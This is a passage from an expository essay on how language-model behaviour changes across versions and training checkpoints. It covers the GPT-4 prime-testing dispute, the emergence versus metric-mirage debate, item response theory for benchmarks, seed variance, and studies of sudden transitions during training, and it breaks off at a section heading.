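*How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), a much-publicised paper, compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models that ran ChatGPT at the time. In one test, the models were told to reason step by step about whether a given number was prime. All 500 questions had the same right answer. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 97.6% to 2.4%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 7.4% to 86.8%. GPT-4's average answer shrank from 821 characters to about four, because the June version mostly skipped the reasoning and gave only the verdict.

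Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that all 500 numbers in the original test were prime, and tested the same versions on 500 composite numbers, each the product of two primes. The March version of GPT-4 almost always answered that a number was prime, and the June version almost always answered that it was composite. GPT-3.5 had changed in the opposite direction. Even the long answers mostly only looked like reasoning. For 19,997, the March version of GPT-4 listed the possible divisors and said that none of them worked, without trying any.

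When a test contains only primes, the correct answer is always "prime." If GPT-4 had ignored the number and said "prime" 97.6% of the time in March and 2.4% in June, its accuracy in each month would have depended only on the share of primes in the test.

| Share of primes | March accuracy | June accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.6% | 2.4% | −95.2 points |
| 75% | 73.8% | 26.2% | −47.6 points |
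| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 0 |
| 25% | 26.2% | 73.8% | +47.6 points |
| 0% | 2.4% | 97.6% | +95.2 points |

The same change in behaviour could look like a collapse, no change at all or a breakthrough.

Chen and colleagues revised their paper on 1 August 2023 in response to the criticism, and reported that GPT-4's accuracy on an even mix of primes and composites had fallen from 84% to 51%. This drop is about a third of the original one but still large. The 84% score also suggests that Narayanan and Kapoor went too far in calling all four versions equally awful, since a model that always says "prime" would score only 50% on an even mix. The choice of composites may explain the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had excluded every number with a factor below 30 so that a model couldn't tell the answer from the last digit, but this also removed the easiest composites.

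An isogloss between the March and June versions of GPT-4 is justified if it marks a difference in their answers about primes. It's much less clear where to draw a line for the ability to recognise primes. Other test items show hardly any boundary between the two versions. On 467 visual puzzles, more than 90% of their outputs were identical.

### Easy and hard questions

Researchers call an ability emergent when larger models suddenly succeed at a task on which smaller ones showed no progress. Wu and Lo (2024), in *U-Shaped and Inverted-U Scaling Behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, asked whether anything changes during the flat stretch before such a jump. They collected the answers of 56 models to the 14,042 questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, and sorted the questions into ten groups by how well the models below the apparent threshold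 did on them. They based their score on the probability of the right option, so it could register small improvements.

The flat stretch contained opposite trends. On the hardest questions, performance first got worse as models grew and later improved. On the easiest, it first improved, then got worse, and finally rose steadily. These changes roughly cancelled out up to the threshold. After it, both groups improved and the overall score rose sharply. Wu and Lo found versions of this pattern in six datasets.

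This invented example shows how the cancellation works. It has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and each column represents a larger model than the one before.

| | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 60% | 70% | 60% | 80% |
| Hard questions | 30% | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Average | 45% | 45% | 45% | 65% |

Judging by the average, nothing seems to happen until Model 4. If 80% of the questions were easy, the averages would be 54%, 60%, 54% and 74%, and a reader would see a peak at Model 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) treats mixing easy and hard questions as one of several ways a test can create an apparent threshold, and recommends looking at the groups separately before calling a jump real.

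As models improve, they may at first get worse at hard questions, because the questions contain a trap that takes some ability to fall for and more to avoid. One question asks where heat *doesn't* flow from, according to the second law of thermodynamics. On average, smaller models gave the right option a probability of 0.18, below the 0.25 of a blind guess. They gave 0.29 to an option that would be right without the "doesn't".

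The easy group is harder to interpret. One question in the easiest tenth is roughly what share of Americans supported the Social Security Act in 1935, which few people would call easy. The right answer was option A, and smaller models gave it a probability of 0.44, but they might have favoured A for reasons unrelated to history. If the group contains many such lucky matches, its scores would probably fall for a while as models lose these biases. Wu and Lo instead relate the fall to double descent, a pattern in which test error falls, rises and falls again as models grow.

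Two features of the design limit how well the study's results apply to checkpoints. The 56 models were separate models that differed in training compute, not successive copies of one model. Wu and Lo also placed the threshold by eye and then used it to decide which models would define difficulty. However, they fitted the easy and hard trends using only models below the threshold and predicted the later jump on three datasets better than a standard S-curve did. The opposite trends therefore seem to contain information that is lost in the average.

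### Letting the models grade the questions

Item response theory was developed for human exams, and it estimates the properties of questions and test-takers together. A common version uses the logistic curve that dialectologists fit to transitions, with a model's ability θ in place of distance. The probability of a correct answer is

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

The item's difficulty *b* is the midpoint of the curve, and its discrimination *a* is the steepness. This is nearly the crossing-point model, with ability in place of training steps. If ability θ rose by a constant amount *r* per step, an item would cross when θ reached *b*, and *w* would be about 1.7/(*ar*). Real models don't improve at a constant rate, so the match is approximate.

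The theory can also be used to calculate how useful an item is for measuring a given model. The item's information is *a*²*p*(1 − *p*), which peaks at its crossing point. An item that the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly provides about 25 times as much information as an equally discriminating one at 99%. The best items for an early checkpoint therefore provide very little information about a late one.

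Hofmann and colleagues used this to build a test that adapts to each checkpoint. They estimated *a* and *b* for the items of six benchmarks from the results of 102 models. Then they tested between 61 and 94 checkpoints from each of six other models, always choosing the unused item that was most informative at the current estimate of ability. For one OLMo model, the method selected steadily harder items as training progressed.

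Over the last 30% of OLMo 2 7B's pretraining, accuracy on 500 random questions from HellaSwag, a test of everyday knowledge, fluctuated around the same level. When the test used 500 adapted questions and measured ability instead of accuracy, the same checkpoints kept improving until the end. A tester using the random questions would have concluded that the last checkpoints were practically the same model.

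The method changes both the test items and the score, replacing plain accuracy with an ability estimate. To separate the two effects, Hofmann and colleagues also estimated ability from random items. They measured how consistently scores rose during training, on a scale where 1 means the scores never fell.

| Method | 10 items per benchmark | 500 items per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Random items, accuracy | 0.47 | 0.79 |
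| Random items, estimated ability | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Adapted items, estimated ability | 0.76 | 0.88 |

With ten items, nearly all of the improvement comes from choosing them well, but with 500, about two thirds comes from the ability estimate.

Difficulty estimates describe a question only in relation to the models tested on it. If all 102 models failed two questions, the method would treat them as equally hard, even if one were much harder. Estimates are also unreliable for flat items, where the probability of a correct answer barely changes with model ability. In *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026), difficulty is a ratio with discrimination in the denominator, so it becomes unstable when discrimination is close to zero. If the numerator is 0.2, a discrimination of 1 gives a difficulty of 0.2, while a discrimination of 0.01 gives 20. A flat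 item has no meaningful crossing point, so its position on a map should be left blank. On MMLU, college mathematics and abstract algebra were among the subjects with the lowest average discrimination.

The wording of a question matters too. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, analysed the answers of more than 100 models to two benchmarks translated into several languages. Item difficulty was the most stable across translations, discrimination was the least stable, and some individual items shifted noticeably. If the same pattern holds during training, rewording items would probably change their transition widths more than the order in which they cross.

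### Wrong answer keys and items that reverse

Performance on some items appears to get worse because the answer key is wrong. As models improve, they give the correct answer more often and lose points for it. On a map of crossing points, this would look like the loss of an ability.

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, used the pattern to search for errors in seven benchmarks, with answers from 114 models. They fitted each item twice, once assuming that an extremely able model would always match the answer key and once assuming that it never would. They flagged the item if the second fit was better. Of the 200 most suspicious items, 95% were mislabelled. The method flagged 874 items in all, and 81% of them were either mislabelled or had no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. An AI model made these judgments by weighing the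 opinions of several strong models, so the percentages depend on those models being right.

Adapted tests seem to avoid mislabelled questions without screening for them. Hofmann and colleagues found an average of 0.75 mislabelled questions per 100-question MMLU session with random selection and 0.01 with their own method, probably because mislabelled questions discriminate poorly between models.

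Automatic cleaning risks removing valid questions, though. Among small models, the thermodynamics question would look much like a mislabelled one, because better models would get it wrong more often. Removing every such item would also remove the real reversals that Wu and Lo found, making the models look more orderly than they are. The panel that Land and Bikel used reduces this risk because it included the strongest models available, which would have had a good chance of answering such questions correctly. Someone should still read a flagged question before deleting it.

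Real reversals also violate the crossing-point model's assumption that each item rises only once. In *Microstate Response Model*, Lee and Jo (2026) developed a version of item response theory for human exams that allows several hidden reasons behind each answer. They proved that, in this version, the probability of a correct answer can dip and recover only if there are at least two ways to get the item right. With the heat question, one way might be a lucky guess and the other an understanding of the negation. Lee and Jo so require the score on the whole test, but not on each item, to rise with ability. A map of checkpoints therefore needs to record every crossing of an item and its direction, since there may be more than one.

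### What a fair sample requires

A sample of test questions can be representative only of a stated population, and language models have no natural population of questions. Wang and colleagues drew their validation text from the same sources as the training data, so their results apply to that mixture of web pages, books, mathematics and code. A company that wants to know whether an update will affect its customers should sample from the requests those customers send. The two samples might show different boundaries, and each could be correct for the population it came from.

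The tester should write down the population of possible items, then draw from it at random, before seeing how the versions under comparison perform. If difficulty has to guide the selection, the difficulty estimates should come from other models. Hofmann and colleagues did this by excluding their six test models and close relatives from the 102 models used to estimate item difficulty.

A yes/no test should also balance questions whose answer is yes with questions whose answer is no, and a multiple-choice test should spread the right answers evenly over the options. Items from a single template shouldn't count as independent evidence. If a model gives the same guess to 500 questions about primes, those questions provide little more evidence about it than one would.

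Questions that every version gets right or every version gets wrong also belong in the sample. They don't help locate a boundary, but without them we can't tell how much of the model's behaviour the boundary affects. If 60 of 1,000 items change together and the other 940 stay the same, the 60 form a bundle, but most of the model's behaviour has not changed.

The results should include every item's curve along with the average, so that readers can estimate *s* and *w* separately and look for groups that move in opposite directions. Readers can then check whether the boundary depends on particular items by comparing random halves of the set. With 1,000 items and a spread of 500 steps, the mean crossing points of the two halves should usually lie within about 60 steps of each other. But two halves of a biased set would agree just as well, so a stronger check is to have a second team write its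 own items from the same description of the population and see whether the boundary appears at the same place.

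## Can the scoring rule make a gradual change look sudden?

Even with a fair sample of questions, the scoring rule can move a boundary or sharpen it. Suppose a model has to copy a ten-digit number and gets nine digits right. Exact-match scoring gives it zero, while scoring by digit gives it 90%. A model that slowly improves from five correct digits to nine still scores zero under exact match, and then one more correct digit raises its score to 100%. Since 2023, researchers have argued about how many of the sudden gains in language models arise this way.

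### The mirage argument

Wei and colleagues introduced the idea of emergent abilities in 2022, with examples such as multi-step reasoning. If such abilities really appear suddenly, nobody can predict them from the results of smaller models.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that the choice of metric often produces the jump. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes their central claim that "nonlinear or discontinuous metrics produce seemingly emergent abilities", while linear or continuous metrics show smooth, predictable changes. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately produced apparent emergence in networks trained on vision tasks. They argued that if a smoother score rises steadily, the ability was predictable, but they didn't object to all-or-nothing scoring in itself.

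*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) examined the metrics used in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, and found that most never showed emergence. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, questions how the 2023 paper counted emergence. That paper's emergence score divides the total gain by the median step from one model to the next. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the total gain is 85 points and the median step is 10, so the emergence score is 8.5. That is below the paper's cut-off, although most people would call the last step a jump. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

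### What exact match does to a curve

Suppose an answer has *k* parts and the model gets each part right with probability *s*, independently of the others. On average, it gets a share *s* of the parts right, but the whole answer right only with probability *s*^*k*.

| Accuracy per part | Exact match, 3 parts | Exact match, 10 parts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.001 |
| 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
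| 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.60 |
| 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.90 |

When accuracy per part rises 15 points, from 0.80 to 0.95, the ten-part score rises 49 points. *Brain in a Vat* (2023) points out that testing only a few models exaggerates the effect. Someone who had only the models with per-part accuracies of 0.50, 0.80 and 0.99 would see ten-part scores of roughly 0, 0.11 and 0.90, and might well report a breakthrough.

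How much exact match sharpens a transition depends on the shape of the per-part accuracy curve. If accuracy per part rises linearly from 0 to 1 over 1,000 steps, it takes 800 steps to go from 10% to 90%, while the exact-match score for ten parts takes only about 195. But if each part already follows the S-shaped curve of the crossing-point model with *w* = 50, the transition shrinks only from 128 steps to 74, and the crossing point moves 75 steps later. For an item that already changes quickly, exact match affects where the boundary is drawn at least as much as how sharp it looks.

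The scoring rule can steepen a change only by a limited amount, because the ten-part score never rises more than ten times as fast as the accuracy per part. For the score to jump from 10% to 90% between two neighbouring checkpoints, the accuracy per part must rise from 79% to 99% between them, which is itself a large change.

The parts of a real answer are rarely independent. Whether a model has learned to carry digits, for example, may determine whether it gets a whole sum right or nearly all of it wrong. In the extreme case where all the parts succeed or fail together, exact match equals the accuracy per part, so it doesn't make a change look more sudden.

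### Cut-offs

A cut-off that turns a continuous quantity into pass or fail can make the score jump even when the quantity changes gradually. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (Alpay and Alakkad, 2026) proves this in general form. Let *s*(*n*) be a model's confidence in the right answer at size *n*, and suppose it never falls and approaches 1 as *n* grows. Let the score be 0 while *s*(*n*) is below a threshold τ, and 1 from then on. The score jumps at the first *n* where *s*(*n*) reaches τ, even if no step in *s* exceeds some tiny amount chosen in advance.

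In their example, the confidence is *s*(*n*) = 1 − 1/*n* and the threshold is τ = 0.9. Between *n* = 9 and *n* = 10, the confidence rises from 0.889 to 0.900, and the score goes from 0 to 1.

The proof is short, and it doesn't identify which real jumps arise this way. A companion result, more useful in practice, is that under a continuous scoring rule, small enough steps in confidence always give small steps in the score. Anyone who suspects that a cut-off caused a jump can therefore rescore the same outputs with a continuous rule, and if the jump remains, the cut-off did not cause it.

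Many ordinary tests count only the model's most probable answer, which creates a hidden cut-off. On a two-option question, the result changes from wrong to right when the probability of the right option goes from 0.49 to 0.51. The average over a thousand questions still rises gradually unless many results change at once, which depends partly on how the tester chose the questions.

Alpay and Alakkad also gave nine language models a small test, which they present as an instance of their theorem. Six of its items asked for two numbers each. Eight models got none of the six fully right, and the ninth, Qwen3 14B, got all of them. With partial credit, the eight weaker models scored from 0 to 1 point out of 6, and Qwen3 14B scored 6. Alpay and Alakkad argue that partial credit rose gradually across the panel, but the jump is still there under the continuous score, so this is a poor example of a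 mirage. Perhaps the panel had no model of intermediate ability.

### A jump in a single training step

Researchers can follow a change more closely during fine-tuning, because they can test the model after every step. In *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning*, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni (2026) wrote ten sentence openings, each with an intended last word and a near-synonym as its rival. In one, an orphan watches other families through a window "with quiet", where the intended word is *longing* and the rival is *yearning*. Their score compares the two words using the model's probabilities and its embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside the model. Each possible next token counts towards whichever of the two words it resembles more.

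All the weights of a small model, SmolLM-360M, were trained for 50 steps. The score for the *longing* sentence barely moved at first, then changed at step 9 by 33.7 times its average change per step. For the other sentences, the largest change in one step was between 4.3 and 18.7 times the average.

To test whether such a jump meant that the model's representation of the two words had suddenly reorganised, Prakash and Dontabhaktuni repeated the training with LoRA, which left the embeddings frozen. Some jumps persisted, so they concluded that the jumps arise in the softmax, the final formula that converts a model's raw scores for all tokens into probabilities, and that nothing underneath changes abruptly.

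Freezing the embeddings rules out the explanation that they reorganised, but the rest of the conclusion is much less secure. With the embeddings frozen, the number of sentences that jumped fell from nine to none in SmolLM-360M and from ten to none in GPT-2-medium. It stayed at ten in LLaMA-3.2-1B, which Prakash and Dontabhaktuni could not explain, and several sentences also jumped in Pythia-70M. Other layers were still training in every case, so they could still have changed suddenly.

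The softmax is also too smooth to make a gradual change look as sudden as they claim. They report that the probability of *longing* leapt from about 0.5 to 0.95, so its odds rose from 1:1 to 19:1. That requires its raw score to gain about 2.9 on its rivals taken together. The gap they measured between *longing* and *yearning* grew by only 0.009 in that step, which would multiply the odds of *longing* over *yearning* by 1.009. That gap leaves out the other rivals and the lengths of the embeddings, which affect the raw scores. If the probabilities are right, the raw scores must have jumped as well.

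The size of the jump also needs checking. Their formula gives a score of about 0.28 to a model that assigns *longing* a probability of 1, yet they describe a rise to 0.95.

In another of their results, the sentence ending in *purpose* changed gradually at a learning rate of 0.00002 and jumped at 0.00003. This is useful for mapping checkpoints because a higher learning rate can fit the same change into fewer steps, so two training runs may show different transition widths for the same item, even under the same scoring rule.

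### Tipping points in pretraining loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues tested the mirage argument directly in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024). They trained three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights, on 2.5 to 3 trillion tokens of English and Chinese text. About every 43 billion tokens, they tested a checkpoint on twelve benchmarks. They plotted the scores against pretraining loss, the average penalty on the training text, instead of model size. Checkpoints with the same loss scored about the same, whichever model they came from. Twenty-eight smaller models, trained separately on 33 to 500 billion tokens, followed the same curves.

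Scores on eight benchmarks improved from the start. On the other four (MMLU, a similar Chinese exam called C-Eval, and the English and Chinese versions of a set of school maths problems), every model stayed at chance until its loss had fallen to about 2.2, and then improved gradually. The curve bends at that point, but this is a much less abrupt change than a jump from failure to success.

Du and colleagues rescored MMLU and C-Eval with two continuous measures to see whether the bend would disappear. One was the probability of the right option, which also started to rise only when the loss had fallen to about 2.2. The other was the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the truth, so lower is better. A model that gives each of four options a probability of 0.25 gets 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. The Brier score improved before the loss reached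 about 2.2, but it did not fall below 0.75. The models were apparently becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

Like MMLU, the reading test RACE consists of multiple-choice exam questions with worked examples in the prompt, and Du and colleagues scored both by accuracy. Accuracy on RACE improved from the beginning, so scoring multiple-choice questions by accuracy doesn't create a bend by itself. Du and colleagues suspect that the MMLU curve bends because the test is harder.

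Their result shows that a continuous metric doesn't always remove the threshold. Other explanations of the flat stretch remain possible. For example, Wu and Lo found opposite trends on easy and hard MMLU questions, which can cancel out under a continuous score too. Du and colleagues scored the maths problems only by exact match, so the late start there might come from needing every step in a long chain to be right. But that start came at the same loss as on the two exams, which would be quite a coincidence if exact match had caused it. The figure of 2.2 doesn't carry over to other model families, because loss depends on the training text and on how the model divides it into tokens.

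### What eighty runs show that one does not

Most studies of emergence train one model at each size, but the result of a training run also depends on its seed, the number that sets the random starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many copies of each model with different seeds. They note that Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's analysis left jumps unexplained in about 8% of the BIG-Bench datasets with the most abrupt gains.

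In one experiment, researchers trained 200 small transformers at each of several sizes to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results formed two clusters, with some runs generalising well to the longer sums and others failing. With larger models, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually, but the most common result jumped from failure to success.

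Training only one model at each size can mislead. Suppose each run either fails or succeeds, and the probability of success is 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% at four increasing model sizes. A researcher who trains one model at each size has a 54% chance of seeing a single clean jump from failure to success, with luck deciding where it appears. There is a 39% chance that some larger model fails where a smaller one succeeded. Only a researcher who trains with many seeds at each size would see the steady rise of 20 percentage points from one size to the next.

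Exact match did not create the two clusters, which remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced it with the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, averaged over all the sums. This loss is a natural continuous counterpart to exact match, since one bad digit is enough to spoil a sum under either rule.

They found the same pattern in larger models. Training a language model from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they took Qwen2.5, an existing model family, and replaced its last attention layer and its output layer with random weights. They then trained it further on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions, with 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture. These are the results for the version with 0.5 billion weights:

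| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | MMLU accuracy across 80 runs |
|---|---|
| 5% | Most runs near 0% |
| 10% | One cluster near 0%, another at 25% or more |
| Over 20% | All runs around 25% or higher |

At the 10% mixture, the clusters also appeared in the loss, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). With the 1.5-billion-weight version, the runs no longer split at that mixture, and all of them reached roughly 25% or more.

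An accuracy near 0%, far below the 25% of a blind guess, means that the model wasn't producing valid answers. The split is therefore mostly between runs that learned to answer in the required format and runs that didn't, and has little to do with knowledge of law or chemistry. In a third experiment, on turning statements into questions, some runs learned the correct English rule and others learned a simpler one based on word order, even though the data and settings were the same.

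Some thresholds remain even with hundreds of seeds. Transformers with one layer failed on the longer sums at every width, and the cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly at three layers. Zhao and colleagues interpret this as the minimum capacity for the task. A typical run succeeded only at a larger size, so a study with one run per size would probably have put the minimum too high.

These experiments compare finished models of different sizes or with different training data, so they don't show how quickly a successful run acquires its ability. They are still relevant to releases, because retraining a model with a new seed may add or remove a skill even if the developer hasn't changed the data or the design. The isogloss between the two versions would be real, but another pair of runs might not reproduce it.

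### A small transformer learns to spell

Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, followed individual training runs over time. They trained a transformer with 3.6 million weights to predict Shakespeare's text one character at a time, using five random seeds. At each checkpoint they generated 30,000 characters, split them into words, and counted a word as correct if it occurred in the training text.

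Several measures shifted together around steps 230 to 250, while the loss curves stayed smooth. The average correct word grew from about 1.5 to 2.5 letters. The variety of incorrect words peaked and then collapsed, and *you* replaced the fragments *y* and *yo*. Two further measures described how evenly correct and incorrect words were spread through the text. Hong and Hong argue that a scoring artefact would not make so many continuous measures change at once.

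The measures are less independent than they look because they all come from the same generated text. The model produced that text by always choosing the most probable next character. If it gives a space 34% and the letter *o* 33% after *y*, it writes *y* every time, but a shift of two points towards *o* makes it write *yo* every time. One small change in the probabilities can therefore alter word length, vocabulary and error counts together.

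The measures of evenness add even less evidence. Hong and Hong counted the correct words in windows of 21 words and divided the variance of the counts by their mean. They treated a ratio of 1 as a sign of randomness and lower ratios as a sign of order. But if each word is correct with probability *q*, independently of the rest, the mean is 21*q* and the variance is 21*q*(1 − *q*), so the ratio is 1 − *q*. For incorrect words it is *q*. As *q* rises from 0.1 to 0.9, the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.1 for correct words and rises from 0.1 to 0.9 for incorrect ones. Hong and Hong present this reversal as a change of regime, but a rising share of correct words would produce it even if the correct words fell at random.

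The timing is also somewhat imprecise. The variety of correct words grew fastest between steps 250 and 400, and some figure captions place the transition near step 350. The generated text clearly changed from fragments to short words. To find out whether the model itself changed as quickly, one could plot the probability of *o* after *y* at every checkpoint, or regenerate the text by sampling characters in proportion to their probabilities. Hong and Hong acknowledge that another way of generating text might move the transition.

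### Which sharp changes remain

The mirage argument is strongest for long answers scored by exact match and for single items where a small change in probability can flip the result. In both cases the gradual improvement could have been measured, so the jump is no reason to think that training changed anything suddenly. Hong and Hong's transition may well be another such case, but someone would need to repeat the experiment without the cut-off to find out.

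The bend that Du and colleagues found on MMLU and C-Eval marks the start of a gradual climb. The scoring rule does not cause it, though averaging over questions may. The clusters that Zhao and colleagues found are also real differences between models, and no choice of metric has removed them. Their work undermines the inference that an ability appears at a fixed size because it jumped there in one series of models.

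The best evidence for sharp changes within a single training run is still the loss on individual tokens that Wang and colleagues recorded. Loss is continuous, and a single token involves no averaging, so neither a scoring cut-off nor a mixture of questions can explain the sharp drops. The drops also came at similar times across seeds, whereas some of Zhao and colleagues' runs never acquired the abilities they studied.

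A map of checkpoints should therefore state the scoring rule used to draw each line. Testers who save the probabilities as well as the answers can draw the line under two rules without further testing and see whether it moves or blurs. The stricter rule is sometimes the right one. A bank account number with nine of its ten digits correct is useless, so someone who needs such numbers copied will care about the checkpoint where exact match passes one half, even if the model had been improving steadily.

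## Do different behaviours change at the same checkpoint?

The loss on a single token can drop sharply during training, but that is only one isogloss, and a boundary between an earlier and a later model requires a bundle of them. Nobody seems to have searched a long series of checkpoints for such a bundle in the way that Ettmayer searched the map of France. But several studies have followed many behaviours through one training run, and they give a fair idea of how often the changes coincide.

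### Comparing the text before and after each point

Arnold, Schäfer and colleagues (2024), in *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models*, adapted a method that physicists use to detect phase transitions, such as water turning to steam. It needs no answer key, because it compares everything a model might write in response to a prompt. The procedure has four steps:

1. Pick a point halfway between two neighbouring checkpoints, and take the *L* checkpoints before it and the *L* checkpoints after it.
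2. For every text *x* that the model might write, average its probability over the earlier checkpoints to get *P*(*x*), and over the later ones to get *Q*(*x*).
3. Calculate how far apart the two distributions are. The measure that Arnold and colleagues mainly used is equivalent to *D* = ½ Σ (*P*(*x*) − *Q*(*x*))² / (*P*(*x*) + *Q*(*x*)), summed over all texts.
4. Repeat this at every point, and treat the peaks in *D* as transitions.

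*D* is 0 if each text is as likely on one side as on the other, and 1 if the two sides have no text in common. Nobody can list every possible text, so Arnold and colleagues estimated *D* from samples.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, *yes* and *no*, and *L* is 1. If the probability of *yes* jumps from 0.2 to 0.8 between two checkpoints, *D* is 0.36. If it rises by the same amount in six steps of 0.1, *D* is about 0.01 at each step. Squaring the difference makes sudden changes stand out. Each prompt has its own curve, so a bundle would appear as peaks at the same step in the curves of many prompts.

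A peak doesn't always mean that a model has learned something. Arnold and colleagues also kept the model fixed and varied the prompt. When the prompt was just a number, every model they tested from Pythia, a family of open models, had a peak between 2020 and 2021. The probable cause is the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens. Pythia's tokenizer turns each number just below 2021 into one token and each number from 2021 upwards into two. Llama and Mistral models, whose tokenizers split numbers differently, had no peak there. This scan compared prompts rather than training checkpoints, but tokenizer differences could also mislead a comparison between two models.

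### When Pythia's outputs changed

Arnold and colleagues scanned Pythia's training using checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. They gave each checkpoint 20 passages of web text and seven very short prompts, such as "I" and "?", and sampled 1,536 continuations of ten tokens for each. They applied the same measure to the weights of individual layers.

With six checkpoints on each side, the average curves for both groups of prompts peaked at the start of training and again near step 80,000. The weights of one layer changed rapidly at about the same time, which may or may not be the cause. Layers also changed rapidly near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 50,000, but Arnold and colleagues report no matching peaks in these averaged outputs.

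With one checkpoint on each side, the short prompts had clear peaks near steps 20,000, 40,000 and 80,000. These were false boundaries, because the outputs changed at a single checkpoint and then went back to almost what they had been. A wider window shrinks such peaks. In the yes/no example, if the probability of *yes* is 0.8 at one odd checkpoint and 0.2 at all the others, *D* is 0.36 with *L* = 1 but about 0.01 with *L* = 6. A lasting jump from 0.2 to 0.8 gives 0.36 with either window. Since one of the odd checkpoints was near step 80,000, the web passages are better evidence of a lasting shift there than the short prompts are.

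Other peaks came at different steps for different prompts. Pythia's map therefore has a dense bundle at the very start, perhaps another near step 80,000, and scattered lines elsewhere. But ten-token continuations of a generic prompt contain little information about skills, so this map shows the model's general writing habits.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, looked more closely at early training, using tests of subject-verb agreement. Pythia 1B's accuracy rose from near 50%, which is chance, to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens, within the first 1.4% of the 286 billion tokens they covered. The curve has a smaller bend at 1 billion tokens, which suggests that the model learned agreement with irregular plurals first and learned to ignore a distracting clause by about 4 billion. At a coarser scale, these changes look like one boundary.

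In another model, OLMo 1B, the changes were more staggered, with steps at 2, 4 and 33 billion tokens. In the multilingual BLOOM 1B, accuracy jumped on all the subtasks at 6 billion tokens, although by different amounts in languages such as English and Arabic. But the earlier BLOOM checkpoint Bayazit and colleagues selected was at 550 million tokens, so changes scattered between those two points would look simultaneous. In all three models, the internal activations kept changing after accuracy levelled off, so a test that a model has already mastered can miss later changes.

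### Smooth curves made of sudden drops

A model's total loss usually falls smoothly, but Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that sudden changes happen throughout training and that averaging hides them. A hundred abrupt drops of 0.01 at different times would look like a gentle slope on the total curve, as with scattered items in the crossing-point model.

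Plotting each example separately solves only part of the problem, because one example may depend on several skills. To predict a digit in a sum, a model has to add two digits and may also have to carry a one. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split the loss by the direction in which the weights move, a method they call projection-oriented loss change allocation (POLCA).

A model's weights can be thought of as a point in a space with millions of dimensions, and each training step moves the point. POLCA first selects a few dozen directions in which the loss surface curves most strongly. It then assigns part of each change in an example's loss to each direction *b*:

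change in loss ≈ Σ (*g*_b *d*_b + ½ *λ*_b *d*_b²).

Here *d*_b is the distance moved in direction *b*, and *g*_b and *λ*_b are the slope and curvature of the example's loss in that direction. Suppose a step moves the weights 0.2 in a direction with slope −1 and 0.1 in a direction with slope +0.5. Ignoring curvature, these moves change the loss by −0.20 and +0.05. The loss falls by 0.15 overall, and the total curve doesn't show that the second move raised it.

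Adding up the contributions over time gives each example one curve per direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues then grouped examples whose curves had similar shapes. They tested the method on a small transformer learning to add three-digit numbers and compared it with simpler ways of splitting the loss.

| Curves used for grouping | Highest share of carries in any group | Groups with a late breakthrough |
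|---|---|---|
| Total loss of each example | 51% | 0% |
| Loss split by individual weight | 79% | 2% |
| Loss split by POLCA direction | 97% | 36% |

A breakthrough is late if it happens after step 1,000, when the average loss had levelled off. The total loss separated the digit positions fairly well but not the carries. POLCA also found the carries without access to labels for them, which is good evidence that the group is real. Clustering methods such as Kessler's put every place in some group, but POLCA's can leave examples out as outliers.

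The count of late breakthroughs is weaker evidence. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve accelerates most, and even a very gradual curve has such a moment. The 36% shows that many groups changed late, but not that they changed abruptly. Evidence of abrupt change has to come from the plotted curves, several of which drop steeply.

The method also worked on a model with 40 million weights trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions the researchers kept, 22 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group consisted of places where *to* or *from* follows the first clause of a sentence. In another direction, one group of noun phrases improved while a similar group declined, which offset part of the improvement, as with Wu and Lo's easy and hard questions.

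Each of these groups is a small bundle whose members share a skill, much as one sound shift affects *maken*, *ik* and *Appel*. The bundles appear at different times and together form a continuum. So far this applies only to small models, because POLCA needs frequent checkpoints and a calculation of curvature that takes a lot of compute.

### Seventy-six tasks in OLMo 3

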